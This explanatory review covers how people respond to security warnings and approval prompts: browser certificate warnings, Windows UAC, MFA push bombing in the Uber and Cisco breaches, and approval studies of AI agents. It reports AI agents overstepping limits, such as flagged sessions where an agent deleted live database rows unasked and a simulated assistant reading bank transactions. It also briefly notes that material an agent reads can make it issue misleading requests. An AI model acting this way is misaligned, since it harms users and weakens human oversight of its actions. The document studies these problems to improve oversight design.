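The belief that people ignore security warnings came partly from laboratory work on *certificate warnings*, also called SSL warnings, which a browser shows when it cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the real website. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) showed these warnings to 100 people as they looked up information online. On their bank's website, 90% of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3. Lorrie Cranor, who worked on the study, told SC Magazine that "People don't read warnings and don't understand them when they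 do read them."

Other researchers later repeated the experiment and got similar results. But more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by measuring what people did on their own computers.

### Twenty-five million warnings

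Akhawe and Felt studied 25,405,944 warnings, all of which people could bypass, using statistics that Firefox and Chrome sent to their makers in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through.

| Browser | Malware | Phishing | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 7.2% | 9.1% | 33.0% |
| Chrome | 23.2% | 18.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox's certificate figure is the least secure of the six. It comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all seen by people testing pre-release versions.

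The columns also differ in how often the warning was right. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list of dangerous sites that was almost never wrong, so nearly everyone who clicked through made a mistake. Certificate warnings were often false alarms. Felt's slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, list causes such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Earlier research had found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of certificate warnings, and many of them may therefore have judged correctly that nothing was wrong.

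Users can also mistake a real warning for a false alarm. Chrome users clicked through 11.2% to 24.9% of malware warnings, depending on the week, while the rate for Firefox stayed within a percentage point of its average. Both browsers used the same list of dangerous addresses, but when a well-known site loaded an advertisement from one of them, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, and Firefox blocked the advertisement without asking the user. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users disbelieved warnings about sites they trusted.

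### How long people looked, and how often they had seen it

Chrome also recorded how long each certificate warning stayed on the screen. Of the people who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who turned back took longer, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds. Many people in both groups decided too quickly to have studied the page.

The evidence on repeated exposure comes from comparing the reasons for the warning:

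| Reason for the warning | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time for about half to click through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name mismatch | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed the most common kind of warning fastest and most often, which is consistent with fatigue. But the researchers compared three kinds of warning and did not follow individuals as their warnings accumulated. They suggest another possible explanation, that an expired certificate surprises people because it usually appears on a site that worked normally before.

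The same figures suggest that some people were reading the warnings. Chrome gave the reason in the main text, and the share of people who went ahead varied by 24 percentage points depending on the reason. Firefox didn't give the reason until a later dialog, and there the share varied much less, from about 80% to 88%. In about a fifth of cases, people who opened that dialog unticked a box that would have made the exception permanent. Almost nobody asked for more information, so anything a user needs in order to decide has to be on the first screen. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details".

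Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more expert than average, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. This is a concern for coding agents, whose users are mostly programmers.

### Explaining the gap between Firefox and Chrome

Chrome's users clicked through twice as many certificate warnings as Firefox's, partly because Firefox remembered an exception and Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If someone turned back from one site and visited another nine times despite its warning, Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record ten and a rate of 90%. Chrome also didn't let anyone bypass warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal. This removed cases from the data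 where people would probably have been careful, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that it could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested how much design mattered by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). Over ten days they recorded 130,754 warnings, split at random between Chrome's usual design and six others. People clicked through 67.9% of the usual warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies. The real Firefox warning also had an extra confirmation dialog, which the researchers thought might account for another eight percentage points. They estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates.

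Most of the individual features the researchers tested had little effect. A drawing of a policeman staring at the user left the click-through rate at 68.9%, and a red traffic light left it at 68.8%. A drawing of a criminal lowered it to 66.5%. Restyling the Firefox copy to look like a Google product and removing its picture made no difference. An extra click deterred few people, since 98% of those who took the first step towards continuing also took the second. By elimination, the researchers suspected that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button mattered.

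Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning, separating the wording from the rest of the design (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They replaced text about certificates and operating systems with the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The new text required about a sixth-grade reading level, down from eleventh. They also made the option to leave a bright blue button and the option to continue a plain grey link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". They call this *opinionated design* because its appearance promotes one choice.

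For a month in 2014, they tested the versions on users of pre-release Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group.

| Text | Design | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording raised the share of warnings that people obeyed by about one percentage point, and the new design raised it by another 26. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, based on more than 20 million warnings before the change and more than 20 million after it. It was still 61% in the period ending in early January 2015. Novelty doesn't easily explain an improvement that lasted for months, but most users saw a certificate warning once a month or less, so they had little opportunity to get used to the new one.

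### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understood the new warning better, using 7,537 responses to short online surveys that each showed the text of one browser's warning in a neutral layout. One question asked what might happen if the person ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers, malware on the computer or a hacker reading the email. The second is right, because the threat is someone intercepting the connection. With Chrome's old text, 37.7% chose it, and with the new text 49.2% did, which is close to the 50% that guessing would have produced.

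Another question asked what a hacker might see if the person ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% correctly picked bank statements alone, the same share as with the old text. Most people thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer. With every browser's text, however, people rated an attack as more likely to succeed when someone was paying bills than when someone was watching films. This is sensible because a bank is less likely to have set up its site badly.

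The researchers had wanted people to make informed decisions and regarded obedience as second best, but obedience is what the redesign achieved. It probably made people more willing to turn back, with little sign that it made them better at telling an attack from a badly configured server. The researchers could not check this because Chrome's statistics did not show which warnings were caused by real attacks.

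This may be good enough for a warning, because turning back exposes the person to nothing new and so needs no informed consent. Consent matters for the 38% of warnings that people still clicked through, and the surveys contain no evidence that those people knew what they were accepting. An approval prompt built on the same principle could produce more refusals without making any approval more meaningful.

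### Asking less: Windows and website notifications

User Account Control prompts, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, are closer to an agent's prompts. They ask for approval before software makes a change that affects the whole system, usually with no evidence that anything is wrong. According to Microsoft data in Fathi's *User Account Control* (2008), people at first met at least one of these prompts in 50% of their sessions, and this had fallen to 33% by Vista's first major update. A session was the time from logging on to logging off, up to a day.

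Software makers probably deserve most of the credit. Many programs had been requesting administrator powers they didn't need, and developers fixed them because the prompts were embarrassing. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Prompts also become less frequent on a new computer as its owner finishes installing things.

Users approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update, when prompts were rarer, so they did not become more selective. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit. That seems likely, since only 13% of participants in a laboratory study could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence. If one prompt in a thousand was dangerous, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99.9% of them, and most of the 9% that users refused would have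 been harmless.

Some of the irritation came from what the prompts asked. One user complained of being "asked if I want to do what I just told the computer to do." For Windows 7, Microsoft changed the default so that a prompt appeared when a program tried to change the system, but not when the user changed a Windows setting. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (2009) explains that this should let people concentrate on the remaining prompts. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* lists other reductions, such as merging several prompts about one download or file operation. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reported the company's forecast of the overall effect.

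*Update on UAC* (DeVaan, 2009) describes Microsoft's comparison of the new default with Vista's setting in two groups of people using an early build. People began to find the prompts irritating when they saw more than two in a session. They saw that many in about 15% of sessions with Vista's setting and 4% with the new one. The two groups had malware on their computers at about the same rate, but DeVaan doesn't give the rates or the size of the groups, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The rates may also have been similar because malware can steal or delete all of a user's files without administrator powers, and so without setting off the prompt, as Russinovich points out in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009).

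Microsoft also designed new prompts that showed where a file came from and who had published it. In laboratory tests of these designs, 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing the dialog.

Reducing the number of prompts weakened security. To avoid prompting users about its own settings, Windows 7 automatically approved many of its own components if they carried the Windows signature and sat in a folder that ordinary programs couldn't modify. Russinovich acknowledged that other software could exploit this to gain administrator powers. Sixteen years later, Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) announced an optional mode for Windows 11 that removes automatic approval for this reason, and warned that users may see more prompts. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, the user must confirm each administrative operation with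 a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft withdrew an early release because of a reliability problem. It has begun to release the feature again, switched off by default, according to a forum guide, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*.

Browsers found a simpler way to interrupt users less with notification requests. Websites used to open a pop-up asking to send notifications, often before the user had read any of the page. In early 2020, Firefox began showing a small icon in the address bar instead, and Chrome did the same for people who usually refused and for sites that most people refused. A user who ignores the icon has in effect said no, and can continue reading. This works because the page can do what the visitor came for without the permission. An agent usually can't continue its task without the approval it requests, so it would sit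 idle if the user ignored a quiet icon.

### What heeded warnings have in common

The warnings people obeyed most were rare, were almost always right, and made the safe choice easy and obvious. The evidence is stronger for some of these traits than for others.

A safe default with a clear recommendation has the best support, because Chrome's experiment assigned designs at random and the design raised the share of people who heeded the warning by 26 percentage points. A low rate of false alarms has good but less direct support. Within each browser, people clicked through certificate warnings at least three times as often as malware warnings, although the two dangers also differ in how easy they are to picture. Rarity has the weakest support, and it clearly isn't sufficient. In 2013, copies of Chrome that showed any certificate warnings averaged 3.7 in about five weeks, and people still dismissed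 70% of them. The habituation experiments are better evidence that frequent warnings do harm.

Agent prompts meet few of these conditions. A two-hour session could produce 90 prompts, nearly all about harmless actions. The safe default is the hardest condition to apply to agents. A browser can recommend leaving a page because it has detected specific signs of danger, while an agent's software typically asks because it can't determine whether the user wants the action. A designer could copy Chrome's layout, with a bright "No" and a hidden "Yes", but most people would soon learn where the "Yes" was. If the layout raised refusals by 25 percentage points regardless of what the prompt was about, a user facing 90 harmless prompts would refuse about 22 more commands that the task needed.

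A more basic difference, in who chose the action, limits how far any of the browser results apply to agents. Browser users picked the site themselves, know why they wanted it and may know whether it normally works, so a warning adds one fact to a decision they already understand. When an agent asks for approval, it has chosen the action, and the user may never have heard of the command or know why the task needs it, or whether there is another way.

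People are also likely to feel more pressure to approve an agent's command than to click through a browser warning. Heeding the warning means giving up the page, but another site will often do. Refusing the command stalls a task the person asked for, and they may not know how to get it moving again. The 93% who turned back from Firefox's malware warnings are therefore a poor guide to how many people would refuse a dangerous command.

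Windows 7 could show fewer prompts by distinguishing the user's actions from a program's and prompting only for the program's. This distinction is less clear with agents, because every command an agent runs is a program's action, and most are also steps towards something the user requested. Prompting for everything a program starts would bring back all the prompts, while exempting everything done at the user's request would let the agent do whatever it decided the request required.

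## Prompts used by attackers: push bombing and the 2022 Uber breach

Browser warnings and Windows prompts appear when the software detects something that requires the user's decision. With some company logins, anyone who has an employee's password can make a prompt appear on that employee's phone, at any hour and often many times in a row. An attacker can therefore choose the time when the employee is least likely to answer carefully.

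These logins use *multi-factor authentication* (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity as well as the password. In push-based MFA, the second proof is a tap on a phone. When someone enters a username and password, the company's identity service sends a request to an app on the employee's phone, and the employee approves or denies it.

Requiring an employee to approve a login with a tap stops a thief who has only the password. But a plain request to approve or deny looks the same whether the employee or a stranger is trying to log in, so the employee has to recall whether they just tried to log in.

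That is usually an easy question, but genuine requests sometimes arrive unexpectedly. *Microsoft MFA Update in May 2023*, a post by the consulting firm Sikich, gives the example of a file-storage app that crashes, restarts and requires the user to sign in again. An employee who has approved a few such requests has learned that an unexplained one can be harmless.

Making approval more laborious doesn't necessarily help. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), written by Microsoft's director of identity security, puts "enter your PIN to approve" in the same weak category as "click to approve". A PIN helps show that the phone's owner is answering the prompt, but not that the owner started the login.

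### Wearing a person down and deceiving them

*Push bombing*, also called an MFA fatigue attack, means sending a person repeated login approval requests until they accept one. An attacker with a stolen password can generate hundreds of prompts in a short time, according to *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The user may then press "accept" by accident or to make the prompts stop.

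Habituation explains little of this, because someone whose phone buzzes for the fortieth time at one in the morning notices the request and may know that something is wrong. The requests keep coming until the person accepts one, which wears down their willingness to refuse. A tap made to end harassment is a poor example of a voluntary decision, even though the login system treats it as permission.

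Deception instead gives the employee a reason to think that accepting is correct. A caller might claim to be from technical support and say the request is part of a repair. If the employee believes the caller, one request may be enough.

Attackers often combine the two because a flood of prompts creates a problem that a fake helper can offer to solve. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecom company's yearly study of data breaches, describes the same combination in an attack without login prompts. Attackers sign an employee up for large amounts of spam, then pose as the help desk and offer to fix it if the employee shares access to their computer. Limiting login requests would protect a worn-down employee but would do little for one who believes the caller.

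### What happened at Uber

The best-known case of push bombing is the September 2022 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber described the attack in its *Security update* (2022) on September 19, four days after first disclosing it. Malware had infected a contractor's personal device and exposed their Uber password, which the attacker probably bought on a criminal marketplace. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. These requests kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

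From that account the attacker got into several other employees' accounts, which gave them elevated permissions on a number of internal tools, including Google's office software and the messaging service Slack. They posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image. They also appeared to have downloaded some Slack messages, and they accessed or downloaded information from a tool the finance team used to manage invoices. They could see Uber's dashboard for reports of security flaws, but Uber said it had already fixed the flaws in any reports they accessed.

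When Uber wrote about the breach, it was still investigating and had not found that the attacker had changed its code or reached the systems that run its apps, the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories, or any user accounts. To contain the attacker, the company disabled many internal tools, replaced the keys to many of its services and froze changes to its code.

The attacker gave a different account of how they got the password. HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*, a security firm's summary of press reports, says the attacker claimed to have posed as corporate IT staff in a text to an Uber employee and persuaded them to reveal a password. Uber's statement mentions no such message. Help Net Security's *Uber says Lapsus$ gang is behind the recent breach* (2022) adds that the person claiming responsibility for the breach gave their age as 18, and that Uber did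 not explain why it blamed the hacking group Lapsus$.

Uber didn't say how many requests the contractor received, over what period, or why they accepted one. The case therefore shows that repeated requests can succeed against someone who doesn't accept every one, but not whether the contractor was worn down, made a mistake or was deceived. The attacker needed only one acceptance. If the contractor had ignored or denied 20 requests and accepted the twenty-first, they would have let the attacker in despite responding correctly about 95% of the time.

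### Lapsus$ and the breach of Cisco

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, studied Lapsus$ and several similar groups. Its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes Lapsus$ as a loose group with eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them teenagers, that broke into well-defended companies mostly with familiar techniques. The Board did not try to determine which group carried out each attack, so its findings apply to the groups collectively.

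The groups sent floods of prompts, sometimes late at night or at other inconvenient times. In a few cases they also posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve the requests. Some groups paid employees and contractors of the target companies for services that included approving login requests. A clearer prompt would not have stopped those insiders, because they knew what they were approving.

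The Board interviewed or received written answers from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, but only six of the 12 targeted companies it contacted gave it any information. Its review is good evidence of what these attackers did, but it can't reliably show how often each technique worked.

Cisco Talos (2022), the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published an unusually detailed account of a breach at Cisco. It reports that an employee had saved their Cisco password in a browser that copied it to their personal Google account. An attacker took over the Google account and found the password. Over several days, callers with various accents then told the employee that they represented support organisations the employee trusted. The attacker also sent many push requests, and the employee eventually accepted one.

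The attacker then registered several new devices for approving logins to the employee's account. With these devices, the attacker could approve later requests without the employee, so the employee's one approval worked much like pressing "always allow". Cisco discovered the breach in May 2022, removed the attacker and found no evidence that they had reached critical systems such as those for product development.

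Uber's statement lists Cisco among the companies that Lapsus$ breached. Cisco Talos was more careful, and attributed the attack on Cisco with "moderate to high confidence" to someone who sells access to company networks and has ties to Lapsus$ and other groups.

### How often people accept, and how common the attack is

Weinert reports that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. He doesn't explain how Microsoft measured this, who the users were or what they believed was happening. Because the figure covers only first requests, it measures how often people approve an unexpected login through carelessness, habit or confusion, rather than through fatigue.

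A patient attacker can succeed even if people wrongly accept only 1% of requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that a person would accept at least one would be about 10% after ten requests and 63% after 100. Requests to one person aren't independent, because some people would never accept and others would become more likely to as the night went on. The calculation fits better when the attacker has 100 employees' passwords and sends each employee one request. The chance that at least one accepts is again about 63%, and no employee receives enough prompts to become tired or suspicious.

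Other unexpected requests succeed at a similar rate. Verizon found that a median of 1.4% of people clicked in simulated phishing campaigns by email, and about 2% in campaigns by voice call or text message. The second figure is based on only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email. Neither type of campaign involved approving a login, but both results suggest that a small share of any workforce will comply with an unexpected request.

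An experiment could separate the effect of repeated requests from that of a call by varying the two independently. Some participants would get one request and others 50, and half of each group would also get a call from a supposed help desk. Microsoft's 1% figure covers only the simplest of these conditions, one request with no mention of a call.

Estimates of how common push bombing is depend on what is being counted. According to the security company DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 report found push bombing in 14% of social engineering incidents, which are attacks that manipulate people. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts social engineering at 16% of breaches. If push bombing still made up 14% of that category, it would account for about 2% of all breaches. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines data from two years and applies a share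 of incidents to breaches, which are a subset of incidents.

### What each remedy changes

The simplest defence is to limit how many requests an account can receive. If each request independently has a 1% chance of being approved, cutting 100 requests to five would lower the attacker's chance of getting one person's approval from 63% to 5%. It would also spare the employee the harassment that makes a later mistake more likely. But a limit doesn't help against an attacker who sends one request to each of many people, or who telephones first. If the limit also blocks genuine requests, an attacker can use it to lock the employee out.

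*Added context* gives the employee more information for judging a request. Microsoft's version shows which app the person is logging in to and an approximate location based on their internet address, so a request from another continent is easy to spot. However, the Board found that attackers used commercial services to make their connections appear to come from near the target, to avoid automatic alarms. This would also make the location in the prompt look right. Context also helps only if the employee reads it.

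With *number matching*, the login page displays a two-digit number that the employee must type into the phone app. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they don't have to judge whether the request looks suspicious. If they typed a random number to stop the prompts, they would approve the login about one time in 100. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), an advisory from a government security team in Western Australia, points out that every login attempt produces a new number, so sending more prompts gains the attacker little.

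Number matching is therefore a strong defence against wearing people down, but it protects them less well from deception. Weinert acknowledges that the attacker can see the number and tell it to the victim. He adds that users shouldn't accept a number from someone else, but an employee who believes they are talking to the help desk may well do so. Having to pass on the number forces the attacker to contact the employee, which takes more effort than pressing "log in" again and gives the employee another chance to become suspicious. The Board also warns that number matching remains open to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their login details.

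With *phishing-resistant keys*, employees don't have to judge whether a login request is genuine. The main standard, FIDO2, uses a secret stored in a small hardware key or in the employee's own device. The employee still touches the key to log in, but the browser passes along the website's actual address, and the key produces a valid response only for the site where the employee registered it. Even a convincing imitation at a different address can't get a response it can use. The key also has to be with the device that is logging in, so a distant attacker can't send an approval request to the employee's phone.

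The Board found hardware-backed FIDO2 the most resilient method and urged organisations to adopt it, while accepting that many struggle with how it reduces usability and disrupts everyday work. Even with hardware keys, attackers can deceive support staff instead of the employee. Some of the attackers telephoned support desks and persuaded staff to override an employee's protection by resetting the employee's login details.

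Companies can also treat denied requests as signs of stolen passwords, which is more useful than only blocking a single attempt. The system sends a push request only after someone has entered the right password, so if an employee denies a request they didn't start, a stranger probably has their password. WA SOC advises security teams to investigate every denial, and Microsoft offers a setting that makes users change their password after a risky login attempt fails.

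### After number matching became standard

By September 2022, almost 10,000 organisations were using Microsoft's number matching every day. Weinert reports that in studies of customers' live systems, number matching and added context together "eliminated" MFA fatigue attacks. Weinert doesn't say how many customers were studied, how long the studies lasted or how Microsoft counted attacks. Since customers had both features, the studies also can't show how much each contributed.

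Microsoft made number matching standard for everyone who uses push notifications in its Authenticator app, as ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reported. Sikich dates the change to May 2023.

Fraudulent approvals continued elsewhere. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* (2024) reports that 25% of the incidents its team responded to in the first quarter of 2024 had the same underlying cause, a user accepting an attacker's push request. This doesn't show that number matching failed, because the team sees only organisations that already need help, and many companies use approval apps from other makers. The percentage could also stay high while such attacks become rarer, if other kinds of attack become less common too.

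In Verizon's 2026 findings, *pretexting*, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, was the way into 6% of breaches and has become a more common start to ransomware and extortion attacks. Attackers posed as help-desk staff, or called the real help desk posing as employees who needed a password reset. This is what one would expect if number matching had made floods of prompts less useful than deception. But these figures don't compare companies before and after number matching, and attackers may have turned to phone calls for other reasons.

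### How far the comparison with agents holds

People often cite push bombing as a warning about AI agents. With both, a person answers a stream of similar requests, approving is the quickest way to stop the interruptions, and one wrong approval can undo all the correct refusals before it.

The largest difference is that the right answer to an unprompted login request is always "no". Refusing does almost no harm even if the request is genuine, because the user can log in again. Users need no technical knowledge to follow this rule, and it separates good requests from bad ones so well that attacks should be easy to refuse even when very few requests are dangerous.

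An agent's user has no rule like this. Because the agent chose the commands, the user can rarely say clearly whether they asked for a particular one. Most of the agent's requests are legitimate, so refusing every unexpected one would stop the work. The Uber contractor could have avoided the mistake by remembering whether they had just tried to log in, but a programmer asked to approve `python3 setup.py` can remember the whole session and still not know what to answer.

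Repeated prompts are also a much weaker sign of an attack with agents. Seven login requests in ten minutes are strong evidence of a stolen password, but an agent session with 90 prompts in two hours produces them at about the same rate when nothing is wrong, so an alarm based on volume would go off constantly. It might still be useful for the software to pause an agent that keeps attempting something the user has already refused. The software would have to recognise the same aim behind a differently worded command, which is harder than counting logins.

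Deception carries over to agents more directly than exhaustion does. Material that an agent reads can lead it to make misleading requests. Cisco's attacker had to phone an employee and pose as someone from a trusted organisation, so the employee had a stranger to be suspicious of. An agent's misleading request appears in the user's own software, during a task the user assigned, so training people to distrust unexpected callers does not prepare them for it.

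The login remedies don't fully carry over to agents either. Number matching works because an employee who didn't start the login normally can't see the number. An agent's user is already looking at the session, so copying a code from the screen would prove that they were present, not that they wanted the action. Copying the recipient's address or the folder name would be better, but it wouldn't have helped with the supplier invoices, where the recipient was correct.

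Security keys work because whether to allow a login depends on one fact, the website's address, which software can check exactly. Some agent requests are similar. Software can check whether a payment is going to an account the user has already approved, and refuse it without asking anyone if it isn't. It is much harder for software to check whether an attachment contains only what the user meant to share.

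## How people respond when AI agents ask

Claude Code users approve almost all of its permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before it started work.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But the company also says that most prompts are probably about safe, routine commands, and people ought to approve those. As with the Windows prompts, the approval rate can't separate reflex from good judgment, because it depends on three things at once:

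approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*).

Here *p* is the base rate of danger, *f* is the share of safe requests that people refuse, and *c* is the catch rate. Three very different users could all approve 97% of their prompts:

| Base rate of danger | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |
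| 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 97% |

The users in the bottom two rows face equally dangerous requests, but one stops every dangerous request and the other stops none. When dangerous requests are rare, the share that a user stops has almost no effect on the approval rate.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the method may also have changed.

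Users may reject plans more often than single prompts simply because a plan contains many decisions rather than one. If users objected to each decision in a plan 3% of the time, as they do with single prompts, and rejected the plan if they objected to anything, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions without scrutinizing any decision more closely. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't built anything yet. Still, the 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to say "no" when they have something they can judge. Anthropic has also found that users tend to want to exercise judgment most over the overall strategy.

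People's settings are better evidence of what they think of the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned prompts off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. About half of command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad. A typical one let the agent run any Python code, which in practice is nearly the same as letting it run anything.

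### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. In an Anthropic experiment published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

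Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The testers probably had enough information to refuse more often, since an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

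Taken at face value, the drop is steep, but it explains few of the mistakes. If all the testers had been as alert as the early ones, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143. That would have prevented 36 of the 910 wrong approvals, or about 4%.

Fatigue may still account for more than 4%, because people may already be fatigued early in a session. In the dialog experiments described above, people had stopped noticing changes after only 22 dialogs, and professional testers have probably dismissed thousands of prompts in their careers. But the experiment gives little reason to think that shorter sessions alone would make people good at catching dangerous commands.

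The 13.6% is limited evidence about ordinary use because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and had nothing of their own to lose. Someone may reasonably not care about a command that would wipe a folder in a throwaway environment. The early laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

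It is also unclear how much the testers resembled Claude Code's users. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart calls them "paid developers", according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated reviewer, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

Anthropic has some evidence from real projects, where people had something to lose. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. People evidently do let such actions through in their own work. But the figure can't show what share of harmful actions people catch, because it covers only flagged sessions and leaves out the actions people refused.

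### Supervising an assistant for a day

In August 2026, Yan had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar entries and travel arrangements. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

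Yan compared three ways of handling permission. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had screened the actions in advance. It let eight run and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

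| Design | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens requests | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about everything (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap between the rules group and the screened group was smaller and no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

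The rules gave little protection mainly because most of them left the decision for later. People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Even for private information, 23 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never", although "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping anything the task needed. They couldn't have known this in advance, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

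When the assistant did ask, people in the rules group approved 133 of the 199 overreach requests they saw (67%), compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The rules group had the highest approval rate of the three groups for each of the seven actions.

Selection could explain part of this, since the people who objected most strongly to an action may have written a "never" rule, leaving more relaxed people to answer the prompts. But it can't explain all of it, because 60% of overreach in the rules group still went ahead even when the automatic blocks are counted. Yan also recruited more than half of this group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger among the people assigned at random.

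Yan's study can't show why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that they had already dealt with the risks, so any remaining prompts were probably fine. People also often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the task, participants said whether they would want an assistant to do certain things. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later faced a prompt about that action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

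People in all three groups said afterwards that they felt in control. Those who wrote rules felt no less in control than the others, although more unrequested actions had gone ahead in their group.

Refusal rates differed widely between actions. Among people who saw every request, only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it announce publicly that they were travelling. For each of the other five cases of overreach, between 65% and 68% refused. People turned down $12 travel insurance exactly as often as a request to read their private messages, which suggests that they were not judging mainly by how serious the harm could be. With only 34 people in the group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

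An action can go beyond what the user asked for without being dangerous, and some of the approvals that count as failures in this study were probably real consent. Someone who reads that the assistant is about to call the airport, likes the idea and presses "allow" has authorised the call, even though the original request didn't cover it.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

People refused 59.6% of overreach when Yan's software asked about everything, but only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap.

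| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's "ask about everything" group |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts seen | More than 50 for some people | 18 |
| Harmful requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Content of the prompt | A command | A plain description, with any amount or recipient |
| The participant's main job | A coding task | Judging the requests |
| Real consequences | None | None |

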